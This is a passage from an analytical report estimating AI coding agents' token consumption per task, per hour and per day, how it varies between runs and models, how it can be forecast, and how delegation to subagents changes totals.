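| Mean coding session | SyFI | 40 minutes | 12.9 million | 12.3 million | 43,800 | derived |
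| Simulated vending business | *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | – | over 20 million | – | – | measured |
| Coding index task, Sonnet 5.5 at max | Artificial Analysis | 1.4 hours | 26.4 million | – | – | measured |
| 99th-percentile coding session | SyFI | – | 230 million | 222 million | 680,000 | converted |
| Largest multi-hour project | *SWE-Marathon* | hours | 877 million | – | – | measured |

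A short request takes roughly 50,000 to 500,000 tokens, of which 1,000 to 6,000 are output. Clerical jobs and service cases that start with little context are at the lower end, and brief follow-ups in a long coding session are at the upper end.

A reasonable range for an issue-sized task, such as one bug fix or one feature, is 1 million to 5 million tokens, of which perhaps 10,000 to 40,000 are output. This range is the best supported because several independent groups have measured such tasks with different models. The highest effort settings can raise the total to 10–25 million.

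A task of many hours takes about 5 million to 250 million tokens, but this range is much less certain. The lower end comes from *SWE-Marathon*, where most attempts failed. The upper end is converted from the dollar cost of TraceLab's longest sessions, in which a person may have made more than a hundred separate requests.

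## How many tokens does an agent use in an hour?

A typical coding agent processes about 20 million tokens in an hour of work. About 19 million come from the cache, 0.8 million are fresh input and 67,000 are output. These figures are per agent-hour, which counts the time one agent spends generating text or running tools but not the time it spends waiting for a person.

### Two ways to reach 20 million

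SyFI doesn't publish an hourly rate, but you can derive one from its TraceLab data in two ways. You can divide the trace's token totals by its total response time, the 2,783 hours agents took to complete their users' requests. Or you can start from the average step, in which the model generates for 11.5 seconds and tools run for 16.8 seconds. At 28.3 seconds per step, an agent takes 127 steps an hour, and each step averages about 154,000 input tokens and 523 output tokens.

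| Per agent-hour | From total hours | From average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 128 | 127 |
| Cached input | 18.9 million | 18.7 million |
| Fresh input | 0.84 million | 0.83 million |
| Output | 67,200 | 66,600 |
| Total | 19.8 million | 19.6 million |

Both methods use the same trace, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the rate holds elsewhere. Their results differ by about 1% because the second method double-counts the time when a model generates while a tool is running. Because of this overlap, generation (41.0% of response time) and tools (59.8%) add up to 100.8%.

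Other kinds of parallel work don't inflate the rate. If a developer runs two agents side by side for an hour, the trace has two agent-hours and two agents' tokens, so the rate per agent stays the same. Subagents probably make the rate look too low. While a subagent works, the main agent uses no tokens, but its tool time keeps running. If the trace includes the subagent's log, it counts that period twice; otherwise it misses the subagent's tokens.

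Benchmark results from the previous section offer an independent check, because Red Hat and Artificial Analysis report both tokens and time.

| Work | Tokens | Agent time | Tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench problem, Opus 4.8 | 1.59 million | 5.3 minutes | 18 million |
| SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.5 | 1.61 million | 4.7 minutes | 21 million |
| Coding index task, GPT-6.2 Astra at max | 4.67 million | 25 minutes | 11 million |
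| Coding index task, Fable 5.2 at xhigh | 9.75 million | 53 minutes | 11 million |
| Coding index task, Sonnet 5.5 at max | 26.4 million | 1.4 hours | 19 million |

All five rates are within a factor of two of TraceLab's. The two lowest, Fable's and Astra's, are lower mainly because their contexts were shorter. Fable took about 107 steps an hour and Astra about 122, close to TraceLab's 127, but each step had only 90,000 to 105,000 tokens because every benchmark task starts with an empty history.

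### Most steps are fast and a few are very slow

Agents work at a very uneven pace, which the average step doesn't show. The median step in TraceLab took 4.9 seconds of generation and 0.1 seconds of tool time. An agent that kept up that speed with a median context would process about 86 million tokens an hour.

The average is so much slower because of a few long tool calls. Calls longer than a minute were 4% of all calls but took 85% of total tool time. In Claude Code, 70% of calls finished in under a second, and together they took less than 1% of its tool time.

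Claude Code accounted for most of the tool time, even though Codex made about twice as many calls. Codex's 253,391 timed calls took 418 hours, or about six seconds each. If its untimed calls were about as long, Claude Code's 142,388 calls took the remaining 1,190 hours or so, about 30 seconds each. One reason is that Codex moves long-running commands into the background and checks on them with short calls, while a Claude Code call can last until the command ends.

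Some of this "tool time" is spent waiting for a person. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user a question, and the wait for an answer counts as tool time. In the Codex logs, 78 hours of the time between tool calls and their results wasn't spent running the tools. SyFI suspects that some of the longest delays came from waiting for people to approve commands. Removing all 78 hours would raise the overall rate by less than 3%, but the same calculation isn't possible with Claude Code's logs.

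If tools took no time, the same agents would have done their work in about 1,141 hours. The rate would be 48 million input tokens and 164,000 output tokens an hour.

### Generation speed limits output

The 164,000 figure is close to the most one agent can write in an hour with the models in TraceLab, because a model generates tokens one at a time and an agent can't write faster than its model.

| | Tokens per second, median | Output in an hour of nonstop generation |
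|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, including the wait for the first token | 46.8 | 168,000 |
| Codex, including the wait for the first token | 33.9 | 122,000 |
| Codex, excluding that wait | 61.3 | 221,000 |

The wait for the first token matters because agents write little at each step. The median wait in Codex was about 3.1 seconds, and writing the median output of 184 tokens took about another 3 seconds. A model that wrote twice as fast but took just as long to start would save only about a quarter of the generation time on such a step.

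Input has no comparable ceiling. A model can take in 150,000 cached tokens at a step almost as easily as 15,000, so the hourly input total depends mostly on context length. Long contexts slow generation somewhat. Codex's median speed fell from about 43 tokens per second with 12,000 to 23,000 input tokens to about 29 near 185,000. Claude stayed at 50 to 54 through most of its range and fell to 43 at around 740,000. But Codex's context grew roughly tenfold while its speed fell by a third, so it still processed far more input tokens per hour.

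### The hourly formula and three cases

If g is the average generation time per step in seconds and w is the average time the agent waits for tools, then:

steps per hour = 3,600 / (g + w)

tokens per hour = steps per hour × tokens per step

The three cases below all use TraceLab's average generation time and average tokens per step, and differ only in w.

The first agent runs machine-learning experiments. It takes ten steps with quick tools, starts a 30-minute experiment, waits for the result and begins again. The experiment adds an average of 180 seconds per step. The second is the average TraceLab agent. The third does the same work as the second but never makes a tool call longer than a minute, so its average wait is 2.5 seconds instead of 16.8.

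| | Waits on experiments | Typical coding agent | Rarely waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation per step | 11.5 s | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Tool wait per step | 182.5 s | 16.8 s | 2.5 s |
| Steps per hour | 19 | 127 | 257 |
| Input tokens per hour | 2.9 million | 19.6 million | 39.5 million |
| Output tokens per hour | 9,700 | 66,600 | 134,000 |

Tool waits alone change the rate by a factor of 14. Halving the time the model takes to generate its responses would let the typical agent take 160 steps an hour, only about 25% more.

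The result for the first agent depends on how often it checks the experiment. The table assumes that it makes one call and does nothing until the experiment ends. If it instead checks once a minute, each check is a new step that reads the whole context, and the hourly input rises from 2.9 million to 11.4 million tokens. Codex agents in TraceLab checked more often. Their calls to wait for a running command lasted 19 seconds on average, and many of the steps that made these calls had only about 40 output tokens. At that pace, the first agent would write only about 16,000 tokens an hour but read about 26 million, mostly cached, which is more input than the typical coding agent uses.

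Long waits also turn cached input into fresh input. According to Anthropic's cost guide for Claude Code, the cache lasts an hour for subscribers but only five minutes by default for customers who pay per token. With the five-minute cache, the first agent has to process all 154,000 tokens again after each 30-minute experiment. This changes about 285,000 tokens an hour, a tenth of its input, from cached to fresh. The total stays the same, but fresh tokens cost far more.

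### The rate changes as the context grows

An agent that starts with an empty history uses fewer tokens in its first minutes than later. The agent in the worked example starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 1,750 at each step. At 127 steps an hour, it would read 4.8 million input tokens in the first half hour and 11.7 million in the second.

Compaction limits this growth, so the hourly rate of a very long job depends on how large the context gets before the agent compacts it. An agent that compacts at 200,000 tokens reads an average of about 115,000 tokens per step, or 14.6 million an hour. One that compacts at 900,000 tokens reads about 465,000 per step, or 59 million an hour.

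No single hourly figure fits every job. Twenty million tokens an hour is a reasonable estimate for agents with contexts of around 150,000 tokens, but it's several times too high for a short job and may be several times too low for an agent that fills a million-token window.

### Hours that include waiting for people

A company planning for its staff may care more about tokens per working hour than per agent-hour. The average TraceLab session stayed open for 8.2 hours, and the agent worked for about 40 minutes of that time. Sessions used 1.6 million tokens per hour they were open, but many people left them open overnight or for days. When SyFI capped each pause at one hour, the average session lasted 1.8 hours and used about 7 million tokens per hour, which is closer to what one session uses while its owner is at work.

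An open session can keep using tokens after its user leaves. Anthropic warns that scheduled tasks in Claude Code send the full context each time they run, even if the session is idle. With a 154,000-token context, a one-step task that runs every five minutes would use about 1.8 million tokens an hour.

The gap between total tokens and fresh tokens also affects how an organization sets rate limits. Anthropic suggests that a company with 200 users might request 20,000 tokens per minute per user, or 4 million in total. A typical agent processes about 330,000 tokens per minute while it works, so the company could run only 12 agents at once if the limit counted every token. Excluding cache reads, an agent uses about 15,000 tokens per minute, and the same limit would support about 265 agents. The recommendation makes sense for a company of that size only if the limit excludes most cached input.

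### Daily spending at Anthropic's customers

Companies rarely publish how many tokens their staff use, but some publish their spending. SyFI's estimate of $40,431 for 2,783 hours of work comes to $14.53 per agent-hour. Dividing a company's spending by that rate gives a rough number of agent-hours, and dividing it by TraceLab's blended price of $0.73 per million tokens gives a rough number of tokens, in millions.

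In August 2026, Anthropic's guide gave an average Claude Code cost in large companies of around $13 per developer per active day, and below $30 for 90% of users. The mid-2025 version, *Manage costs effectively*, gave an average of $6 and a 90th percentile of $12.

| Claude Code customers | Spending per day | Tokens | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 2025 | $6 | 8 million | 0.4 |
| Average, 2026 | $13 | 18 million | 0.9 |
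| 90th percentile, 2026 | $30 | 41 million | 2.1 |

By this conversion, the average developer's agents work for a little under an hour on each day of use. Eighteen million tokens would cover about 13 average TraceLab requests, a plausible number for a day's work.

The conversion assumes that these developers work like TraceLab's, but short sessions cost more per token. A median TraceLab session costs roughly $1.56 per million tokens, and at that rate $13 would pay for only about 8 million tokens.

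Changes in the models people use make the comparison over time even less certain. The 2025 guide based its monthly figure on Claude Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 costs 60% as much as Opus. With TraceLab's mix of cached input, fresh input and output in Claude Code, $6 buys about 12 million tokens at Sonnet's prices, and $13 buys about 16 million at Opus's. Customers' spending more than doubled, and their token use grew just as much if they all stayed with Sonnet, but by only 30% if they moved entirely to Opus.

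Developers also seem to be using Claude Code on more days. The older guide's monthly average of $50–60 works out to 8 to 10 days of use at $6 a day. The newer one's $150–250 works out to 12 to 19 days at $13. (The older guide gives its daily figure "per developer per day" and doesn't specify active days, so the two may not be fully comparable.)

### Daily spending at OpenAI

By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of tokens a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), puts the median for October at $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of $23,000 a day for top researchers.

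OpenAI calculated the $600 at API prices, the prices a customer would pay, although Fortune (2026) describes it as computing costs. API prices make the figure more useful for estimating tokens than OpenAI's internal costs would. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

| OpenAI researchers | Spending per day | Tokens at TraceLab's price | Agent-hours at TraceLab's rate |
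|---|---|---|---|
| Median, mid-August | $600 | 0.8 billion | 41 |
| 90th percentile, mid-August | $7,000 | 9.5 billion | 482 |
| Median, October | $2,400 | 3.3 billion | 165 |

A researcher can use more than 24 agent-hours in a day by running several agents at once. Forty-one agent-hours a day would require an average of fewer than two agents running around the clock, and 482 would require about 20.

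OpenAI also measures agent time directly, and these conversions are too high by comparison. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for each workday of human labor, or 24.8 agent-hours per researcher per workday. Heavy users pull this average up, so the median researcher probably used less, but the conversion gives the median researcher 41 agent-hours.

The spending figures allow an estimate of the error. A tenth of researchers spent at least $7,000 a day, adding at least $700 to the average. Another 40% spent at least $600, adding at least $240. The average was therefore at least $940, even if everyone in the lower half spent nothing. Dividing $940 by 24.8 agent-hours gives at least $38 per agent-hour, 2.6 times TraceLab's rate. This assumes that OpenAI's spending and time figures cover the same people and days.

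At TraceLab's blended price, $38 an hour would pay for 52 million tokens, more than TraceLab's agents would use in that time even if their tools ran instantly. OpenAI's researchers may use newer and more expensive models than TraceLab's developers did, which could explain the difference. Longer contexts or more reasoning could also contribute.

The time count may also miss some of the work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how long Codex ran for OpenAI's employees and others. They added together the durations of overlapping runs and included only pauses of up to 30 minutes, but they excluded anything that a batch script started. If OpenAI used the same rule in August, tokens from scripted runs could be included in the spending but not in the hours.

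At $38 per agent-hour, the median researcher's $600 a day would correspond to about 16 agent-hours. If higher token prices explain the whole difference, the $600 would buy about 0.3 billion tokens, compared with 0.8 billion at TraceLab's price. On the same assumptions, October's $2,400 would correspond to about 63 agent-hours and 1.3 billion tokens, though prices and habits may have changed again by then.

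Researchers are also unusual within OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues found that on June 11, 2026, the median employee who used Codex ran it for 2.5 hours, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day. At TraceLab's rate, that is about 49 million and 1.4 billion tokens, respectively. The median employee's total is less than three times that of the average Claude Code customer, even though OpenAI doesn't limit its staff's use.

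Token use at OpenAI was already growing quickly before the August figures. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median researcher's output tokens were 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The fourfold rise in median spending from August to October is a less direct measure of token use, because a switch to a more expensive model could account for part of it.

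## Why does the same task take such different amounts, and can the amount be predicted?

When an agent attempts the same task four times, the longest attempt typically uses about twice as many tokens as the shortest, measured by total tokens. Use varies because the agent chooses its steps as it goes, and each extra step requires it to reread the whole context. Agents are poor at predicting their own token use before they start. A trial run, or the first part of the actual run, gives a better forecast, but runs still differ by chance.

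### Variation between tasks, runs and models

The 16,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified by Bai and colleagues contain four kinds of variation.

| What differs | Size of the difference |
|---|---|
| The problem | About 7 million tokens between the cheapest and the most expensive problem |
| The run | About twice as many tokens in the most expensive of four runs as in the cheapest |
| The model | Over 1.5 million more tokens per problem for Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for GPT-5 |
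| Success or failure | Under 0.5 million (GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) to about 2 million (Kimi K2) more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved |

The gap between problems, shown in the last row, is larger than the average problem's total of 4.17 million tokens. Part of that gap reflects difficulty. Difficulty doesn't explain the gaps between models, whose ranking was much the same on easy and hard problems. Problems that used more tokens also varied more from run to run.

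Token use also depends on the program that runs the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compares 35 successive releases of one agent program. Token use rose over time, but the share of tasks solved stayed flat. Newer releases started with a prompt about 8% longer and took 18% more steps on average. In the 50-step worked example, those two changes together would raise total input by 36%.

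The same model can also use very different numbers of tokens in different agent programs. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 611,500 tokens per SWE-bench Verified problem for Qwen3.8-27B, using OpenHands and DeepSeek Harness. Red Hat's leaderboard lists 2.45 million for the same model in OpenCode, four times as many. Some of the difference could come from different problem samples, reasoning settings or run limits.

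### Why studies report 30, 2 and 1.34

Bai and colleagues report in their abstract that token use differed by up to 30 times between runs on the same task. That is an extreme among 4,000 combinations of problem and model, each run four times, and the average difference is a factor of about 2.

Smékal measured the spread differently, as a geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If a typical run uses 1 million tokens, about two thirds of runs fall between 0.75 million and 1.34 million. Smékal measured cost in dollars, but cost closely tracks token use when the model and prices stay the same.

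A spread of 1.34 and a ratio of 2 are compatible, because the highest and lowest values move further apart as the number of runs grows. If the logarithms of the totals follow a bell curve, the typical ratio is:

most expensive ÷ cheapest ≈ s^d

Here s is the geometric standard deviation, and d is the average distance between the highest and lowest run, measured in standard deviations. The value of d is 2.06 for four runs, 3.08 for ten and 3.47 for 15.

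In a third study, *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on two versions of each of 33 tasks, ten times per version.

| Study | Runs per group | Ratio expected from a spread of 1.34 | Typical ratio observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 4 | 1.8 | about 2 |
| Trivedi and Schmitt | 10 | 2.5 | about 2.5 |
| Smékal | 15 | 2.8 | – |

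The studies agree closely, considering that they used different models, agent programs and tasks. It seems normal for a coding agent to use twice as many tokens in an unlucky run as in a lucky run of the same task.

The factor of 30 doesn't fit this pattern. With a spread of 1.34, the largest ratio among 4,000 groups of four runs would be only about 5 or 6, so a few problems must vary far more than most. In Trivedi and Schmitt's most extreme group, ten runs of one task used between 1.8 million and 14.3 million input tokens. A run that stops after a few steps or gets stuck in a loop could produce an even larger ratio.

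Smékal also found that better task descriptions didn't make runs more consistent. The median spread was between 1.29 and 1.40 for every description. Because the spread is roughly proportional to the average, the tasks that use the most tokens also vary most in absolute terms.

### Extra steps and repeated work

Because an agent re-reads its earlier context at each step, a few extra steps can add a lot of tokens. In the worked example, taking 60 steps instead of 40 nearly doubles the input. Across the releases in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, the correlation between token use and the number of steps was 0.94.

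To see what agents did in those extra steps, Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files again much more often. Each new view adds another copy of the text to the context, and the model processes that copy again at every later step.

Models differed in how often they repeated file actions, even on problems they all solved. About half the file actions of Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 repeated an earlier action on the same file. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 opened and edited files less often and repeated these actions less.

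These comparisons don't prove that repetition causes the high totals, since an agent has more chances to repeat itself in a longer run. An experiment by Trivedi and Schmitt gives some idea of how much repetition affects token use. They made pairs of code bases that behaved the same but differed in tidiness, and gave the agent the same tasks in both. In the cleaner code, the agent returned 34% less often to files it had already edited, but used only 7.1% fewer input tokens. It passed 91.3% of tests in the cleaner code and 92.1% in the messier code.

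That suggests returning to edited files is a modest part of the total, though Bai and colleagues counted a wider range of repeated actions. Depending on the task, agents used anywhere from 47% fewer to 44% more input tokens in the cleaner code. Both authors work for SonarSource, which sells the software they used to measure cleanliness.

The other cause is that agents keep working when they are making no progress. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave a small open-weight model, qwen3-coder-30B, 136 short programs to repair, four times each. Without a budget, it succeeded in 73.5% of the 544 attempts. Another 25% (136 attempts) continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. If those attempts each used nearly 40,000 tokens, they account for almost all of the 5.5 million tokens used in the 544 attempts, and the successful repairs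 used very few.

### Difficulty ratings are a weak guide

Experts' estimates of a task's difficulty only weakly predict how many tokens an agent will use on it. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a professional, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with actual token use and found a Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

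Harder problems used more tokens on average, but the groups overlapped. Of the problems that experts estimated would take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem estimated at over an hour. Of the problems estimated at over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average under-15-minute problem.

The ratings are coarse and cover a narrow range, with only three problems estimated to take more than 4 hours. Human estimates would probably distinguish a five-minute correction from a week-long project much better than they distinguish one bug fix from another.

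### Do more tokens buy success?

Bai and colleagues conclude that spending more on a problem doesn't reliably make an agent more accurate. Across the four runs of each problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then leveled off. Agents were less accurate on the more expensive problems, as one would expect if those problems were harder.

But in these runs the agent decided how long to work. An early mistake can make a run both long and unsuccessful, so long runs can look unproductive even if the extra tokens helped. Measuring the effect of a larger budget requires an experiment that varies the budget.

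Nabi and colleagues tested low token limits and found that more tokens helped when the budget was this tight. When they set a limit of 1,532 tokens on the same 136 repairs, enough for about two attempts at each, the share solved fell from 73.5% to 53.5%. On a second set of 18 programs, the share rose from 63.0% with enough tokens for one attempt to 70.8% with enough for two and 82.4% with enough for four.

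The limit also cut the tokens used per solved repair from 13,720 to 1,179, largely because it ended hopeless attempts early. Telling the model about the limit didn't help, as it then solved 57.9% of the repairs, compared with 60.7% when the prompt contained an unrelated sentence of similar length. The model was small and repaired only single functions, so the percentages may not carry over to large projects.

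In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests. They set high limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per run. Compaction let the agents continue past their context windows, and they could submit up to 999 answers. The table gives the average gain from raising the limit.

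| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

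McFadyen and colleagues describe their token limits as 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. For the two coding tests, however, the table starts from the top of the usual range, and the limit less than doubles. The small gains there show that an agent does nearly as well with 16 million tokens as with 30 million on a SWE-Bench Pro problem, but not how much worse it would do with 1 million.

An agent may also leave a larger budget unused. The researchers ended a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When models didn't know whether their answers were right, 92% of SWE-Bench Pro runs ended this way and 8% ran out of tokens. On Terminal-Bench, 34% of runs ran out, and all six models were still improving at the 10-million-token limit. In a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

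The scoring favors large budgets because a run counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct, so more tokens could raise a score but never lower it. In half the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was right. This mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. A user who can't check the answers would benefit less from a larger budget. The FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems, and its margin of error, 11.0 points, is nearly as large as the gain.

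More tokens help coding agents up to a point, and a budget of several million is often past that point. Bai and colleagues' comparison of runs is consistent with this, but it provides little evidence about agents with tight limits or about tasks such as mathematics, where a long search can help.

### Agents underestimate their own use

Bai and colleagues also asked agents to forecast their token use. Each agent could inspect the code and run existing tests, but had to return an estimate instead of a repair. The eight models made three forecasts for each of the 500 problems.

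The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation. Input was harder to forecast than output for every model except Kimi K2. All the models underestimated token use, especially for input.

The worked example in the prompt doesn't seem to have caused the low guesses. It could have encouraged them, because it forecast 1.27 million tokens for a complex repair, less than a third of the average problem's actual total. But when the researchers repeated the test without the example on the two models that would still follow the instructions, the underestimates got worse and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

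Forecasting a task's token use also takes tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts used about a third as many tokens as the task itself, and GPT-5.2's used less than 6% as many. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task.

A newer model predicts its own token use slightly better than a simple guess does. Ouyang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 forecast its use on SWE-bench Verified, where it averaged 475,600 tokens per problem. Its forecasts missed by 152,000 tokens on average, compared with 179,000 for always guessing the median of earlier tasks. Agents were also overconfident, as the ranges that should have contained the true total 90% of the time contained it 52.7% of the time.

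### Forecasts from past and current runs

Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate program, TokenCast, on records of earlier runs to forecast token use. It estimates how many calls remain and how much the context will grow, then combines the two estimates much as the formula for total input does. It updates the forecast after each call.

TokenCast's forecasts had little advantage before a run started. They missed GPT-5.4's totals by an average of 144,000 tokens, and across all the models and tests they were 2.2% less accurate than the best alternative. During the run, TokenCast's average error fell to 80,000 tokens, compared with 126,000 for GPT-5.4's own forecasts. Part of that drop came from having fewer tokens left to forecast, since the error was 30% of the average total at the start and 28% of the average remaining use later on.

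TokenCast also needs examples of similar work. On kinds of task that were missing from its training data, the errors in its forecasts during a run were 47% larger than those in the agents' own forecasts. After it was trained on 20 tasks of the new kind, they were 15% smaller.

The total for many tasks is much easier to forecast than the amount for a single run. With a spread of 1.34, the standard deviation is about 30% of the average for one run, but only about 3% for the mean of 100 similar runs. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, two complete rounds of testing gave almost identical averages for each release. A company with a long record of similar tasks can therefore plan a monthly budget even if it can't forecast how many tokens the next bug fix will use.

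### An 11-cent trial run

Smékal tried to predict token use from measured runs instead of asking the agent for an estimate. The 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 covered five SWE-bench Verified problems, each with 12 descriptions and three effort levels, with 15 runs of each combination. For each problem in turn, Smékal used the other four to estimate the relative token use of each description and effort level. One trial run on the remaining problem then set the overall level for its predictions.

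Suppose a trial at low effort costs $0.11. Across the five problems, maximum effort cost 4.8 times as much as low effort, so the forecast for maximum effort would be about $0.53.

| Trial runs | Cost of trials | Median error | Forecasts within 50% of actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 161% | 25% |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 67% |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 74% |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 76% |

One trial raised the correlation between forecast and actual cost from 0.08 to 0.72, compared with 0.39 for agents' estimates. A user would still have to budget 1.9 times the forecast to cover the actual cost in 90% of cases.

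The comparison with agents' own forecasts isn't entirely fair, because the trial is a complete attempt at the task. Kimi K3 solved four of the five problems at least 98% of the time, so the trial would usually have completed the task. The method is useful for deciding whether to rerun a task at higher effort or for pricing a recurring job, but not for deciding whether a one-off task is worth starting.

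The 161% error without a trial is also an unusually poor baseline. The estimate was based on only four other problems, and median costs across all five problems ranged from $0.11 to $1.16. Ouyang and colleagues had more past tasks to draw on, and their median guess was off by 38% of average use. The two error measures differ, but a team with good records would probably gain less from a trial than Smékal's figures suggest.

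### Shorter descriptions and the limits of five tasks

In the same runs, shortening the task descriptions to a heading and a user story (a few sentences on what the user needs) raised spending by an estimated 29.7% and the number of steps by 16.4%. The success rate didn't measurably change. The full descriptions had 563 to 938 tokens and included requirements, edge cases and examples of correct behavior.

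Removing only the concrete examples of correct behavior raised the number of steps by 7.0%. Removing the success criteria, which said much the same thing in general terms, had no measurable effect. Of the descriptions that didn't supply the finished fix, the raw output of a failing test, with no explanation, led to the fewest tokens at low effort on four of the five problems. Concrete detail seems to save more work than formal structure.

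The estimate of 29.7% is very uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 5.1% to 58.7%, and the 95% interval just includes zero. The increases on the individual problems were 13%, 16%, 21%, 24% and 115%. Without the last one, the average increase would be about 18%.

All five problems cost more with the shorter description. If the description made no difference, that would happen only once in 32 times. This is fair evidence that vague descriptions cost more for this kind of task, but five problems are too few to show how much more. All five are bug reports from public Python projects, and Smékal used one model and one minimal agent program.

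The run-to-run spread of 1.34 is better supported, because it comes from 15 repeats in each of 165 settings and agrees with two studies of other models. A trial run probably helps with other tasks too, since it measures the new task directly. The 36% error may not hold for other tasks, particularly those that take hours or often fail, because none of the five problems was like that.

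## How does token use grow when many agents work at once?

A group of agents uses about as many tokens as its members would use separately, so 1,000 busy coding agents process about 20 billion tokens an hour. Dividing one job among several agents lowers the job's total if each agent works in a shorter context, and raises it if the agents have to read the same material.

### What happens when an agent delegates

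A coding agent delegates by calling a tool, as it does to run a command. The call contains a written brief, such as a request to find every place where a program checks a password. The agent software starts a subagent with a new context containing its instructions, tool descriptions and the brief. The subagent works through its own loop of steps and returns its last message to the main agent as the result of the tool call. The material the subagent read along the way stays out of the main agent's context.

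Suppose the main agent has 100,000 tokens in its context when it needs to run a 12-step search, and it has 40 more steps to do afterward. As in the earlier worked example, each step adds 1,750 tokens and a new agent starts with 20,000. If a subagent runs the search, its brief and report together add 1,750 tokens to the main context.

| Input tokens | Main agent searches | Subagent searches |
|---|---|---|
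| Main agent, during the search | 1,315,500 | 100,000 |
| Subagent | – | 355,500 |
| Main agent, next 40 steps | 6,205,000 | 5,435,000 |
| Total | 7,520,500 | 5,890,500 |

Delegating the search saves 1.63 million tokens, or 22%. About half of the saving comes from running the search in a shorter context. The rest comes from the 40 later steps, in which the main agent doesn't have to re-read the search results.

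Suppose an agent with a fresh context has four questions to answer about the same code. Each answer takes 15 steps, and the first ten are spent reading the same files. One agent can read the files once and answer all four questions in 30 steps, using 1.36 million input tokens. Four subagents take 60 steps in total, and the main agent takes two more to brief them and read their reports. Together they use 1.98 million input tokens, 46% more. Fresh input nearly triples, from 71,000 to 205,000 tokens. Because the subagents work at the same time, the work takes about as long as 17 steps instead of 30.

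If the four questions had nothing in common, one agent would need 60 steps and 4.3 million tokens, while the subagents would still need 1.98 million. With these numbers, the subagents use fewer tokens than the single agent only when they share seven or fewer of their 15 steps.

Groups of agents may also do more work than one agent would, which could be why the research system behind Anthropic's 15-fold multiplier used almost four times as many tokens as a single agent.

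### 106 subagents in one engineer's log

Vartziotis and colleagues studied a ten-week log of daily work with Claude Code. Its main log showed only a tenth of the tokens that 106 subagents used, because it keeps only the usage of each subagent's last call. In one delegation, eight calls read 284,186 cached tokens in total, but the main log recorded only the 54,079 that the last call read.

| Type of subagent | Delegations | Calls per delegation | Tokens in the main log | Actual tokens | Actual tokens per delegation |
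|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore (searches code) | 57 | 15.6 | 3.28 million | 37.84 million | 664,000 |
| General-purpose | 38 | 6.8 | 1.64 million | 11.08 million | 292,000 |
| Plan (designs changes) | 11 | 16.6 | 1.05 million | 10.85 million | 986,000 |
| All | 106 | 12.6 | 5.97 million | 59.77 million | 564,000 |

The error grows with the number of calls a subagent makes, so it ranged from a factor of 1.4 to 36. The main log recorded no usage for the 17 subagents that ran in the background while the main agent carried on. The researchers recovered the logs of eight of them, which had used 8.3 million tokens, about a million each. Delegated work was therefore at least 6.4% of the engineer's tokens, not the 0.6% recorded in the main log.

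The log also supports the idea that delegation keeps contexts short. The average subagent call processed about 45,000 tokens, compared with 266,000 for the main agent's. If the main agent had made the same 1,334 calls at its own average length, it would have processed 356 million tokens instead of 60 million. The true reduction is smaller, because the main agent already had some of the files in its context and would have needed fewer calls. Delegation also saved money, because most of the subagents' calls ran on the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.

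### A simulated software company

In *Tokenomics*, Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026) measured a different arrangement, in which agents pass work along a fixed chain. They gave 30 programming tasks to ChatDev, an open-source system that simulates a software company, with GPT-5 playing every role from designer to tester. Code review, a dialogue between a programmer agent and a reviewer agent, used an average of 59.4% of the tokens. Writing the first version of the code used 8.6%, and design used 2.4%.

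Input made up 53.9% of ChatDev's tokens, reasoning 21.6%, and other output 24.4%. In TraceLab, input made up 99.7%. The way cached tokens are counted probably doesn't explain the gap, because OpenAI's input figure includes them.

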